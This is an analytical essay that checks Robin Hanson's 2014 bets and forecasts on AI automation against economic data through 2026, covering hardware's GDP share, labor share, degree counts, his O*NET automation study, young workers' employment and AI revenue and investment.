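| What had to happen by 2025 for Hanson to lose | His latest figure in 2014 | Odds he gave | Break-even chance | Known taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware rises above 5% of the US economy | 1.56% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | @harryh, for $50 |
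| US labor share falls below 40% | 58% | 12 to 1 | 7.7% | Chris Hallquist, $100 against Hanson's $1,200 |
| Computing and engineering exceed 15% of college majors | 7.9% | 8 to 1 | 11.1% | None |
| Computer science majors exceed 200,000 | 43,000 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | None |

At 20 to 1, someone who stakes $1 wins $20 if Hanson is wrong and loses the $1 if he is right. If the chance that he is wrong is *p*, the taker breaks even when 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which makes *p* 1/21, or about 4.8%. In general, odds of *N* to 1 break even at 1/(*N* + 1). A taker expects to profit only if the true chance is higher than that, so by offering these odds Hanson implied that he gave hardware less than a 4.8% chance of passing 5%.

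At first, no one took Hanson's hardware bet. Then a Twitter user, @harryh, accepted it for $50. That was presumably @harryh's own stake, in which case Hanson would have risked $1,000. Another user, Sam, offered the same bet to up to five people at 30 to 1, risking $300 against $10 each time. Sam would break even with a 3.2% chance of losing, so this offer took more confidence than Hanson's odds required.

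### How the hardware bet came out

Hanson's figure came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the US national accounts. The Bureau's data, available from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), show that computer and electronics manufacturing contributed $231.5 billion to the economy in 2014 and $299.8 billion in 2024. The whole economy grew much faster. It was worth $17.6 trillion in 2014, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), and about $29.2 trillion in 2024. Hardware's share therefore fell from 1.3% to 1.0%. (The 2014 share is lower than Hanson's 1.56% for 2012, probably in part because the Bureau has revised its older figures.)

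For Hanson to lose, the industry would have had to contribute about $1.46 trillion in 2024, almost five times what it did.

### How the labor share bet came out

The labor share had fallen from 64% to 58% in the decade before the bet. Hanson did not think automation was the main reason, and he thought the other causes might push it down further. That is a good reason to set the threshold as low as 40%, since with a higher one he could have lost the bet even if AI had little effect on the labor share.

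The share kept falling slowly. Fortune (2026) reported from Bureau of Labor Statistics data that it was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) was 1.7% higher at the end of 2024 than in that quarter, which implies a share of about 55% when the bet ended. Hallquist needed the share to fall by 18 percentage points, but it fell by about 3.

The labor share has fallen faster since the bet ended, losing about 2 points in the first eighteen months. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026) and fell further in the third, at an annual rate of 2.9% (FRED, *Business Sector*, 2026). At the pace of those eighteen months, it would take roughly another ten years to reach 40%.

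Some news reports give a lower number because they use a different measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting the year on track to be the only one since 1929 below half. A share of 49.6% would not have won the bet either.

AI cannot explain most of the long decline in labor's share of income. Federal Reserve official Barr said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. AI may have added to the recent drop, but we can't tell how much from the labor share alone.

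### How the two offers on college majors came out

By "majors", Hanson meant students graduating in a subject in a single year, since he gave computer science's 43,000 as part of 1,716,000 "total grads". The National Center for Education Statistics, or NCES (2023), has the same totals for 2010–11. "Majors" could also mean students enrolled in a subject. With 43,000 graduates a year and four years to a degree, computer science could already have had about 170,000 students enrolled in 2010.

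By 2021–22, computer science degrees had risen to 108,503, and computing and engineering together made up 12.4% of bachelor's degrees. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from colleges, counted 112,720 computer science graduates in 2022–23. That number had slightly more than doubled in nine years, and it would have had to grow by 77% in two years to pass 200,000 by 2025.

The 15% threshold was the closest of the four. The combined share had risen by 1.9 points in five years, and at that pace it would have reached about 13.5% in 2024–25. The NCES table shows that it had already reached 14.1% in 1985–86, during the spread of the personal computer. Hanson's list missed this peak because it gave the share only at the start of each decade, when it never rose above 9.7%. A slightly bigger rush into computing than the one in the 1980s would have been enough to beat the threshold,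 even without a revolution in automation. Hanson sensibly gave his shortest odds on this offer.

The number of students is also a doubtful sign of automation, because AI that writes software might make a computing degree less attractive. Computer science enrollment fell at every level of study in fall 2025, during an AI boom, and by 14% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse (2026). The figures do not show why enrollment fell, but one plausible reason is that students worried about competing with AI for programming jobs.

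| Statistic | Threshold | Value at or near the deadline | Latest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware's share of the economy | Above 5% | 1.0% (2024) | 1.0% (2024) | Hanson won |
| Labor share | Below 40% | About 55% (end of 2024) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | Hanson won |
| Computing and engineering degrees | Above 15% | 12.4% (2021–22) | 12.4% (2021–22) | Hanson would almost certainly have won |
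| Computer science degrees | Above 200,000 | 112,720 (2022–23) | 112,720 (2022–23) | Hanson would almost certainly have won |

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a line to his post saying that he had won the bet but Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". Hallquist owed him $100. Hanson did not say whether @harryh had paid.

### What the hardware statistic leaves out

Hanson's argument was about how much hardware people buy, but the statistic he chose measures the value US manufacturers add in making it. According to FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), an industry's value added consists of its workers' pay, its profits and certain taxes. It excludes the cost of the parts the industry buys.

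Suppose a US company spends $1 million on AI servers built in Taiwan. The purchase adds nothing to the output of US hardware manufacturers. If a factory in Texas assembles the servers instead, using $900,000 of imported chips and other parts, the statistic rises by at most $100,000. Either way, the buyer gets $1 million of computing power to use for automation.

Chip design is harder to place. US statistics classify a workplace by its main activity. So when an American company designs a chip and pays a foreign factory to make it, some of the income may appear under wholesale trade or professional services instead of manufacturing. Building a data center counts as construction, a separate industry in the national accounts.

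This problem was already visible in Hanson's own numbers. Between 1997 and 2012 computers spread into almost every office and most homes, yet the hardware share fell by about a third. Production had moved abroad and computing had become much cheaper, so Americans could buy far more of it without US factories earning a larger part of national income. Since the share had fallen during the rise of the internet, it was unlikely to triple because of AI, even if AI became very important.

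The information sector, which includes software publishers and data processing, is a slightly closer measure of the software demand that Hanson would have liked to bet on. Its share of the economy has hardly changed either, rising from 5.5% at the end of 2024 to 5.6% a year later. But the sector also includes film, broadcasting and telecoms, which could hide growth in AI, and much of what companies now spend on AI goes into buildings and chips.

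### How large is AI investment now?

Spending by the companies that build AI data centers is a more direct measure of demand for hardware. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compares the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with the size of the US economy.

| Year | Five companies' capital spending | As a share of US GDP |
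|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These shares are approximate. The totals include spending outside the United States and on things like Amazon's warehouses, but they leave out xAI and several smaller data center companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. For comparison, the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

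From 2022 to 2024 the five companies' spending rose by 46%, while the output of US hardware manufacturers rose by 3%, so Hanson's statistic reflected almost none of the start of the boom.

A better statistic probably wouldn't have changed the result, though. Adding all of the five companies' 2024 spending to the hardware share gives only 1.8%, even with some equipment counted twice. If the hardware share stays at 1.0%, the same sum is 3.4% for 2026 and 4.4% for 2027. So Hanson was right by a wide margin about the period he bet on, but the margin is shrinking fast.

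The surge also fits his 2014 argument that if software were about to take over many jobs, purchases of hardware should rise sharply. They began to do so in 2024, the last year of the bets. This doesn't prove that the jobs will go, because companies buy hardware based on what they expect AI to earn, and they can be wrong. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build more lines than the country needed at the time, and how many went bankrupt around the financial panic of 1873.

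Wachter and Wachter treat the spending as evidence of what the companies believe. The companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match their spending, so their plans make sense only if they expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. In the resulting scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030, depending on whether more jumps of the same size follow. Any share in that range would be a serious problem for Hanson's view that AI's share rises very slowly. But the model behind this range assumes that investors have judged their prospects correctly, which is the point in dispute. AI companies' actual earnings are a better test of it.

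### Would someone who expected fast progress have taken the bets?

Ann and Ben, the two made-up forecasters, have median dates for human-level AI of 2150 and 2045. Suppose that in 2014 Ben gave a 10% chance that AI would be replacing workers on a huge scale by 2025. Because the United States imports much of its hardware, he gave only a 40% chance that the official share would pass 5% even if that happened. His overall chance of winning the hardware bet was therefore 4%, below the break-even chance of 4.8%. Ben would have declined the bet, although he expected human-level AI more than a century earlier than Ann did.

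If Ann put the chance at 0.5%, then what happened was 99.5% likely on her view and 96% likely on his. An onlooker who started at 4 to 1 in favor of Ann should move only to about 4.1 to 1. The result is much stronger evidence against a third forecaster, Cara, who thought hardware had an even chance of passing 5% by 2025. It was about twice as likely on Ann's view as on Cara's, so it should roughly double the onlooker's odds for Ann over Cara.

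In 2014, Hanson was answering people like Cara. Hallquist and @harryh presumably thought their chances were better than break-even, though someone might bet as little as $50 or $100 for fun. Musk's warning was about danger, not jobs, so the statistics don't test it.

Someone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2025 still had reasons to refuse the bet. They would win only if AI had upended most people's work, and $1,200 might not matter much in that world. If the upheaval were as dangerous as Musk feared, there might be no one alive to pay. A ten-year bet between acquaintances is also hard to enforce, as Hanson found when he tried to collect. The small number of takers is therefore weak evidence that those who refused agreed with him.

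A bet on total purchases of computing equipment, wherever it was made, would have matched Hanson's argument more closely. He could probably have won that bet too, with a suitable threshold for 2025. Offering 20 to 1 against a similar rise by 2030 would be much riskier, with AI spending doubling in a year.

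## What did his study of US jobs find, and does it still hold?

Hanson and Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, found no sign of an automation revolution in US jobs between 1999 and 2019. That finding still holds for those years. They also concluded that workers would have little to fear if one came, which now looks too confident. By mid-2026 AI had not caused widespread job losses, but workers in their early twenties were losing ground in the jobs most exposed to it, and AI may well be part of the reason.

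In his 2015 book review for Reason, Hanson wrote that he would like to see how fast automation had displaced jobs in the past. He would consider an unusually high and rising rate "an omen worth noticing". The best-known forecast of the time, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Hanson objected that this figure came mainly from their subjective labeling of 30 kinds of jobs as automatable and 40 as not.

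In October 2019, a moderator at a televised debate among Democratic presidential candidates cited an estimate that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs in ten years. Two months later, in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) checked whether any such change had begun.

### What they measured

Scholl and Hanson took their data from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves, including how automated it is. They gathered 1,505 reports on the automation of 832 types of job. They tried to predict these ratings from each job's pay, its number of workers, two published scores of its vulnerability to automation, and 251 other features.

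They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new technology should make automation rise faster than before and spread to kinds of jobs that older machines could not do.

They measured how well each set of predictors worked by its R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictors account for. The variation is the sum of the squared errors you would make by guessing the average rating for every job. If using the jobs' pay to guess reduces that sum by 15%, pay has an R² of 0.15.

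Pay, employment and the vulnerability scores had an R² of about 0.15. The best 25 job features had an R² of about 0.55, and once Scholl and Hanson included them, the other predictors added little. R² is based on squared errors, so the typical error shrinks by less, about 8% with the first set of predictors and a third with the job features.

The strongest predictor of automation was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, as it does on an assembly line. In *Automation*, a blog post about the working paper, Hanson noted that most of the best predictors fit traditional, mechanical automation. These predictors did not change over the twenty years. If deep learning had been taking over many jobs by 2019, job features that involve seeing, reading or judging should have become stronger predictors.

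Scholl and Hanson also checked whether pay and employment changed as jobs became more automated. On average, neither did. Only one of the six relationships they tested was statistically significant, and it linked more automation to higher employment. That is weak evidence of a benefit, since six tests at the usual 5% standard have about a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

Pay and employment tended to rise and fall together. When employers want more plumbers, both the number of plumbers and their pay go up, but when more people train as plumbers, the number goes up and pay goes down. Scholl and Hanson therefore concluded that changes in demand drove most of the changes in pay and employment. Those swings seemed smaller in jobs where automation had increased.

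### How much can the ratings show?

Most of the ratings that Hanson called expert reports come from people who do the jobs. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) explains that O*NET usually surveys 20 to 40 workers per occupation and uses occupational experts for small occupations.

Workers may change their idea of "automated" as technology improves. For example, a bookkeeper who typed receipts into a spreadsheet in 2001 might have called the job moderately automated. By 2019, software imported and sorted the bank records, but the same bookkeeper might have given the same rating because every bookkeeper had such software, even though it now did much of the work.

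Scholl and Hanson acknowledged this problem and wrote that automation may have increased greatly if standards drifted. One of their results may be a sign of such drift. Between 1999 and 2019, jobs' features became more suitable for automation, enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation, which would move a job from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. Yet the average rating did not rise significantly.

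Drift in standards is less of a problem for the finding about which jobs are more automated. If everyone's standards rise together, a machine operator still reports more automation than a lawyer.

The finding about pay and employment has a different weakness, because changes in a job's automation are harder to measure than its level. With 1,505 reports on 832 jobs, most jobs had only one or two ratings in twenty years. If workers' answers on a five-point scale typically differ by one point, an average of 30 answers would be off by about 0.18 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.26. Noise that large could easily hide a real increase of 0.2 points in a job's automation, along with any effect on pay.

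Averages over all kinds of automation can also hide the effects of one kind. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) reports that a job's exposure to robots or software did predict changes in its employment and wages between 1980 and 2010, even after accounting for workers' rising education. Hanson acknowledged in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that there may be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

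The study's most important limit is that its data end before businesses had much AI to use. As late as September 2023, only 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The study is therefore good evidence against the view that a revolution was already under way in the 2010s but, like Hanson's bets, it hardly tests forecasts of one in the 2030s or 2040s.

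### The update of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 Hanson added a note to his blog post saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data "doesn't change the results much". Neither appears to have published the new analysis, so other researchers cannot check which results Scholl reran or how much they changed.

Even if the note is accurate, we can't learn much from it about language models. The original data contained about 75 reports a year. At that rate, five more years would add about 375, and only about 150 of those, roughly 8% of the combined set, would date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Even a sharp change in those ratings could have little effect on results that cover 25 years.

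Other researchers have since used much better data for the period after ChatGPT.

### The labor market as a whole

For workers in general, these newer studies mostly support Hanson's view. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations in the US labor market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk should have fallen.

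The largest payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), covers a longer period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth with the most such tasks. They found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

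Employers report much the same. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

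Those executives expect AI to have a larger effect soon, predicting on average that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. If either group is right, the next three years will not bring the revolution that Hanson doubted.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found a very different pattern among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

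The gap can come from young people changing jobs as well as losing them, so it doesn't measure the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, the totals become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work. Something like this seems to have happened, because total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Young people still did poorly compared with every older group, where employment grew, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

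The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This helps explain why so few businesses report that AI has changed their employment. A manager who now hires three graduates a year instead of four may not see that as an effect of AI, or as a change at all. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall in some of their jobs amounts to less than 2% of all employment.

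A study of college graduates points the same way. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) estimates each major's exposure to AI from the jobs its recent graduates usually take. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that for the most exposed majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points compared with the years before ChatGPT, and initial earnings fell 13%. Roughly half of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effects shrink as graduates' careers progress, but remain substantial for the most exposed majors.

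Researchers who look at young graduates as a single group find less to worry about. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weakness in their job market. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly in three years, but it was higher as recently as 2017. Both results can be true, because nurses and teachers who are doing well can offset programmers who are not.

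### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by repeating the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, each time controlling for another difference between the two groups. The table gives the results for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points of employment growth.

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap at firms tracked since 2018 | Gap at firms tracked since 2021 |
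|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Higher interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but accounting for education cuts it by half or more, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance. Employers may have become less keen on young graduates, though AI might be the reason, since language models are best at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a weaker market for graduates alone.

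The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether users hand over a whole task or get help while doing it themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not show the same decline in occupations where they mostly get help. Experienced workers in the second group of occupations gained. Rising interest rates should not produce that pattern.

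Timing is a problem for this explanation. According to Palmer, outcomes for the most exposed majors began to diverge immediately after ChatGPT's release, when very few businesses used AI. Some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do more soon, but technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. In the ADP data, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three researchers' summary of their paper, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

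A November 2026 report covers office work more broadly. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group cofounded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

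The 1.5 million depends on a forecast, unlike the 700,000, which is a count. The researchers extended the growth of 2005 to 2019 to reach an expected 33.4 million white-collar jobs, against an actual 31.9 million. If growth would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year anyway, the whole gap would disappear. The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs made up a 3% to 8% smaller share of postings than usual in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This drop is easier to connect with AI, though the "usual" level includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

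I put more weight on the ADP and Census records than on the missing 1.5 million, because the records compare workers in the same period, while the 1.5 million figure relies on an old trend.

### How widely do firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to more than two-thirds, mostly because researchers ask different firms different questions. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI for any purpose in the past two weeks, and counts each business equally regardless of size. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the October data, the share was 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Earlier Census figures are not comparable, because until November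 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

Other sources give higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI.

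These figures count a firm as a user even if one person occasionally uses a chatbot to edit an email. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. So AI's lack of a large effect on total employment is partly due to light use, and is weak evidence about what would happen if firms used AI for most of their work.

### Which of his claims hold?

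| Claim | Years and workers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of jobs that are most automated did not change | 1999–2019, all US jobs | Holds |
| The overall level of automation did not rise | 1999–2019, all US jobs | Uncertain, because raters' standards may have drifted |
| More automation did not change a job's pay or employment | 1999–2019, averaged over all workers in a job | Holds as an average, but small or narrow effects could be hidden |
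| Five more years of data changed little | To about 2024, all US jobs | Plausible but unpublished, with few ratings from after ChatGPT |
| Workers have little to fear from an automation revolution | Experienced workers, to mid-2026 | Not tested, since no revolution has occurred, though they have lost little so far |
| The same claim | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs, 2023 to mid-2026 | Doubtful, though AI's part in their losses is unsettled |

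The claim that workers have little to fear was always the weakest, because Scholl and Hanson inferred it from two decades in which, by their own account, no automation revolution took place. We can learn little from those decades about how such a revolution would affect workers.

Hanson allowed that continued tracking of the same data might later reveal a revolution. The clearest sign would be a change in which job features predict automation. If people who write, program or answer customers began to rate their jobs as highly automated, the speed of equipment would predict automation less well than it did from 1999 to 2019.

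## What did he predict about language models, and what has happened since?

Hanson bet that products like GPT-3 would earn less than $1 billion, and had lost by 2024. He also predicted that AI would take decades to have a large effect on the economy. That prediction is still open, because AI has not yet visibly raised economic growth. But AI can now do work in programming, mathematics and AI research that no system from an earlier boom could do, and its share of income, though tiny, is rising very fast. Both developments count against his median date of 2150 for human-level AI and his forecast that it will not arrive within thirty years.

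### Has he changed his view?

He had not changed it by spring 2025, when he published his latest full statement on the subject.

At about the time of his answer for Return, in 2021 or 2022, he said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that past trends implied "several centuries" before machines earned as much as people. He called this the prediction "if nothing else happens". Brain emulation could speed everything up, civilization could collapse, or an unusually large innovation could break the trend. His median presumably allows for these possibilities, which would explain why 2150 is so much earlier.

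In *AI risk again*, a blog post from March 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Hanson still expected the change to an AI-dominated economy to begin "in the next few centuries". He thought it was an odd time to panic, because chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves and pursue hidden plans. In a note added four days later, he did not dispute the claim that models that predict text could match people with enough data and hardware. But he wrote that such a model would also need to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI before it could improve itself rapidly.

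The 2025 statement is *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" means a general purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, that eventually changes most industries. The online copy is undated, but readers' comments below it discuss events of spring 2025. Hanson wrote that he was "pretty confident" this boom would play out like the others, and that he did not need to follow the technical details to see this. He gave no new date for human-level AI.

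### The billion-dollar bet

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson said the most direct test of the new models was whether customers would pay for them. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that GPT-3-style products would bring in less than $1 billion over what he remembered as ten years. A Metaculus forecasting question about the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, sets the deadline at the start of 2025.

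He lost on either deadline. OpenAI's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) was $1 billion in August 2023, $2 billion in February 2024 and $3.4 billion in June 2024, according to the prediction market *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* At those rates the company took in roughly $1.6 billion in ten months, presumably nearly all of it from language models. Hanson had said in the interview that forecasters were split about evenly, but by the time the Metaculus question closed, they gave him a 0.1% chance.

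Hanson also said that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy, so anyone unsure whether AI would earn that much was "not talking about a revolution". That was fair, and passing $1 billion did not by itself show that a revolution had begun. But Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in three months.

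### Is this boom like the earlier ones?

In the interview, Hanson said these booms come about every thirty years, and he drew a rough rule from the earlier ones. If people have wrongly forecast mass automation five times, the chance that they are right this time may be no more than one in five. Another common rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, which is one in seven here. Both are sensible starting points, but they don't justify much confidence that the forecast will fail again.

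His pattern is also too loose for predicting when a boom will end. In 2025 he dated the ends of the stock market booms to 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon", so the first two gaps are 44 and 27 years. He had already written in 2016 that this boom "must soon bust". In the interview, he placed it "toward the tail end" or at least past its peak. That was wrong, because ChatGPT and most of the investment came later.

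He named some signs that would distinguish a real break from another boom, such as a jump in the value of computer and software companies. He thought AI had moved those prices less than the internet had in the late 1990s. Investment in AI has since gone well beyond that of the internet boom. *The biggest bet in history*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that only the railroads of the 19th century compare with it relative to the size of the economy. But a bubble would also bring heavy investment, so what the systems can do is better evidence of a real break.

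**Mathematics.** Eurisko, one of the programs that drew Hanson into AI in the early 1980s, was the successor to AM, a program famous for rediscovering mathematical ideas such as prime numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures in the same area. A day after finding it, OpenAI had a version that a computer could check line by line. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, objects to companies using famous problems as a benchmark but accepts that AI can now solve major ones.

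In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents did not work and would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). In September 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*).

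**AI research.** The evaluation group METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Such help is a modest version of the ability that Hanson said in 2023 a language model would need before it could improve itself rapidly, though it is far from the sudden takeover he was arguing against.

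Other skilled work is harder to measure. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. This is one manager's judgment, and he says he may be wrong. Wiblin says AI also still struggles to run a business.

These results are very different from those of earlier AI booms. Earlier booms also produced impressive demonstrations, including a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997, but that computer could not write software or prove theorems, and it did not speed up AI research.

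Hanson expects AI to take decades to have its full effect on the economy, even if the demonstrations are impressive. He wrote that steam, electricity and personal computers all took that long because businesses had to reorganize their work and buy other equipment before they could get much value from them. He named economic growth and the share of people in the workforce as two statistics that would show if AI were different.

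So far the evidence on growth fits his view. McCrory told the September audience that productivity had not clearly surged. He gave an explanation close to Hanson's, that large companies have to reorganize their data and give the models the right background before they see much benefit. McCrory nevertheless estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade. An increase that large would be easy to see in the growth figures and would come sooner than Hanson expects.

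AI could also spread faster than electricity did. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that employers should find it easier to take on AI than a new person, because hiring is risky and a company can run another copy of a model it already trusts. He concluded that AI earned so little mainly because it was still much less capable than people, rather than because adoption was slow. If he is right, revenue should rise quickly as the models improve.

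### How large is AI's share of income?

In his answer for Return, Hanson wrote that far more income goes to people than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He would worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income was high.

Nobody publishes this figure, and an estimate can easily count the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a program that reviews contracts. The program's maker pays $60 to an AI developer for the use of its model, the developer pays $40 to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $25 on chips. The four sellers' revenues add up to $225, though the law firm spent only $100. A reasonable way to avoid this is to count only the AI developers' revenue, though this leaves out what the program's maker keeps.

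Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The table compares this with a US economy of about $31.5 trillion, the size implied by Wachter and Wachter's forecast for 2026, and a world economy of roughly $120 trillion.

| Revenue at an annual rate | Amount | Relative to US output | Relative to world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 0.02% | 0.005% |
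| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| Twice that, to allow for other developers and later growth | $200 billion | 0.63% | 0.17% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because both companies have customers all over the world. By that measure, AI developers receive between 0.1% and 0.2% of world income, so Hanson is still right that the share is very low.

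In November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is more than four times the rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. But most of that revenue comes from companies investing in AI they hope to sell later, and adding it to the developers' revenue would count some money twice.

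The share is no longer rising slowly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion. Lee reported in *17 predictions for AI in 2026* that Anthropic's annualized revenue was almost $7 billion in October 2025 and that OpenAI expected to end that year at around $20 billion. The two companies' total nearly quadrupled from those levels in less than a year.

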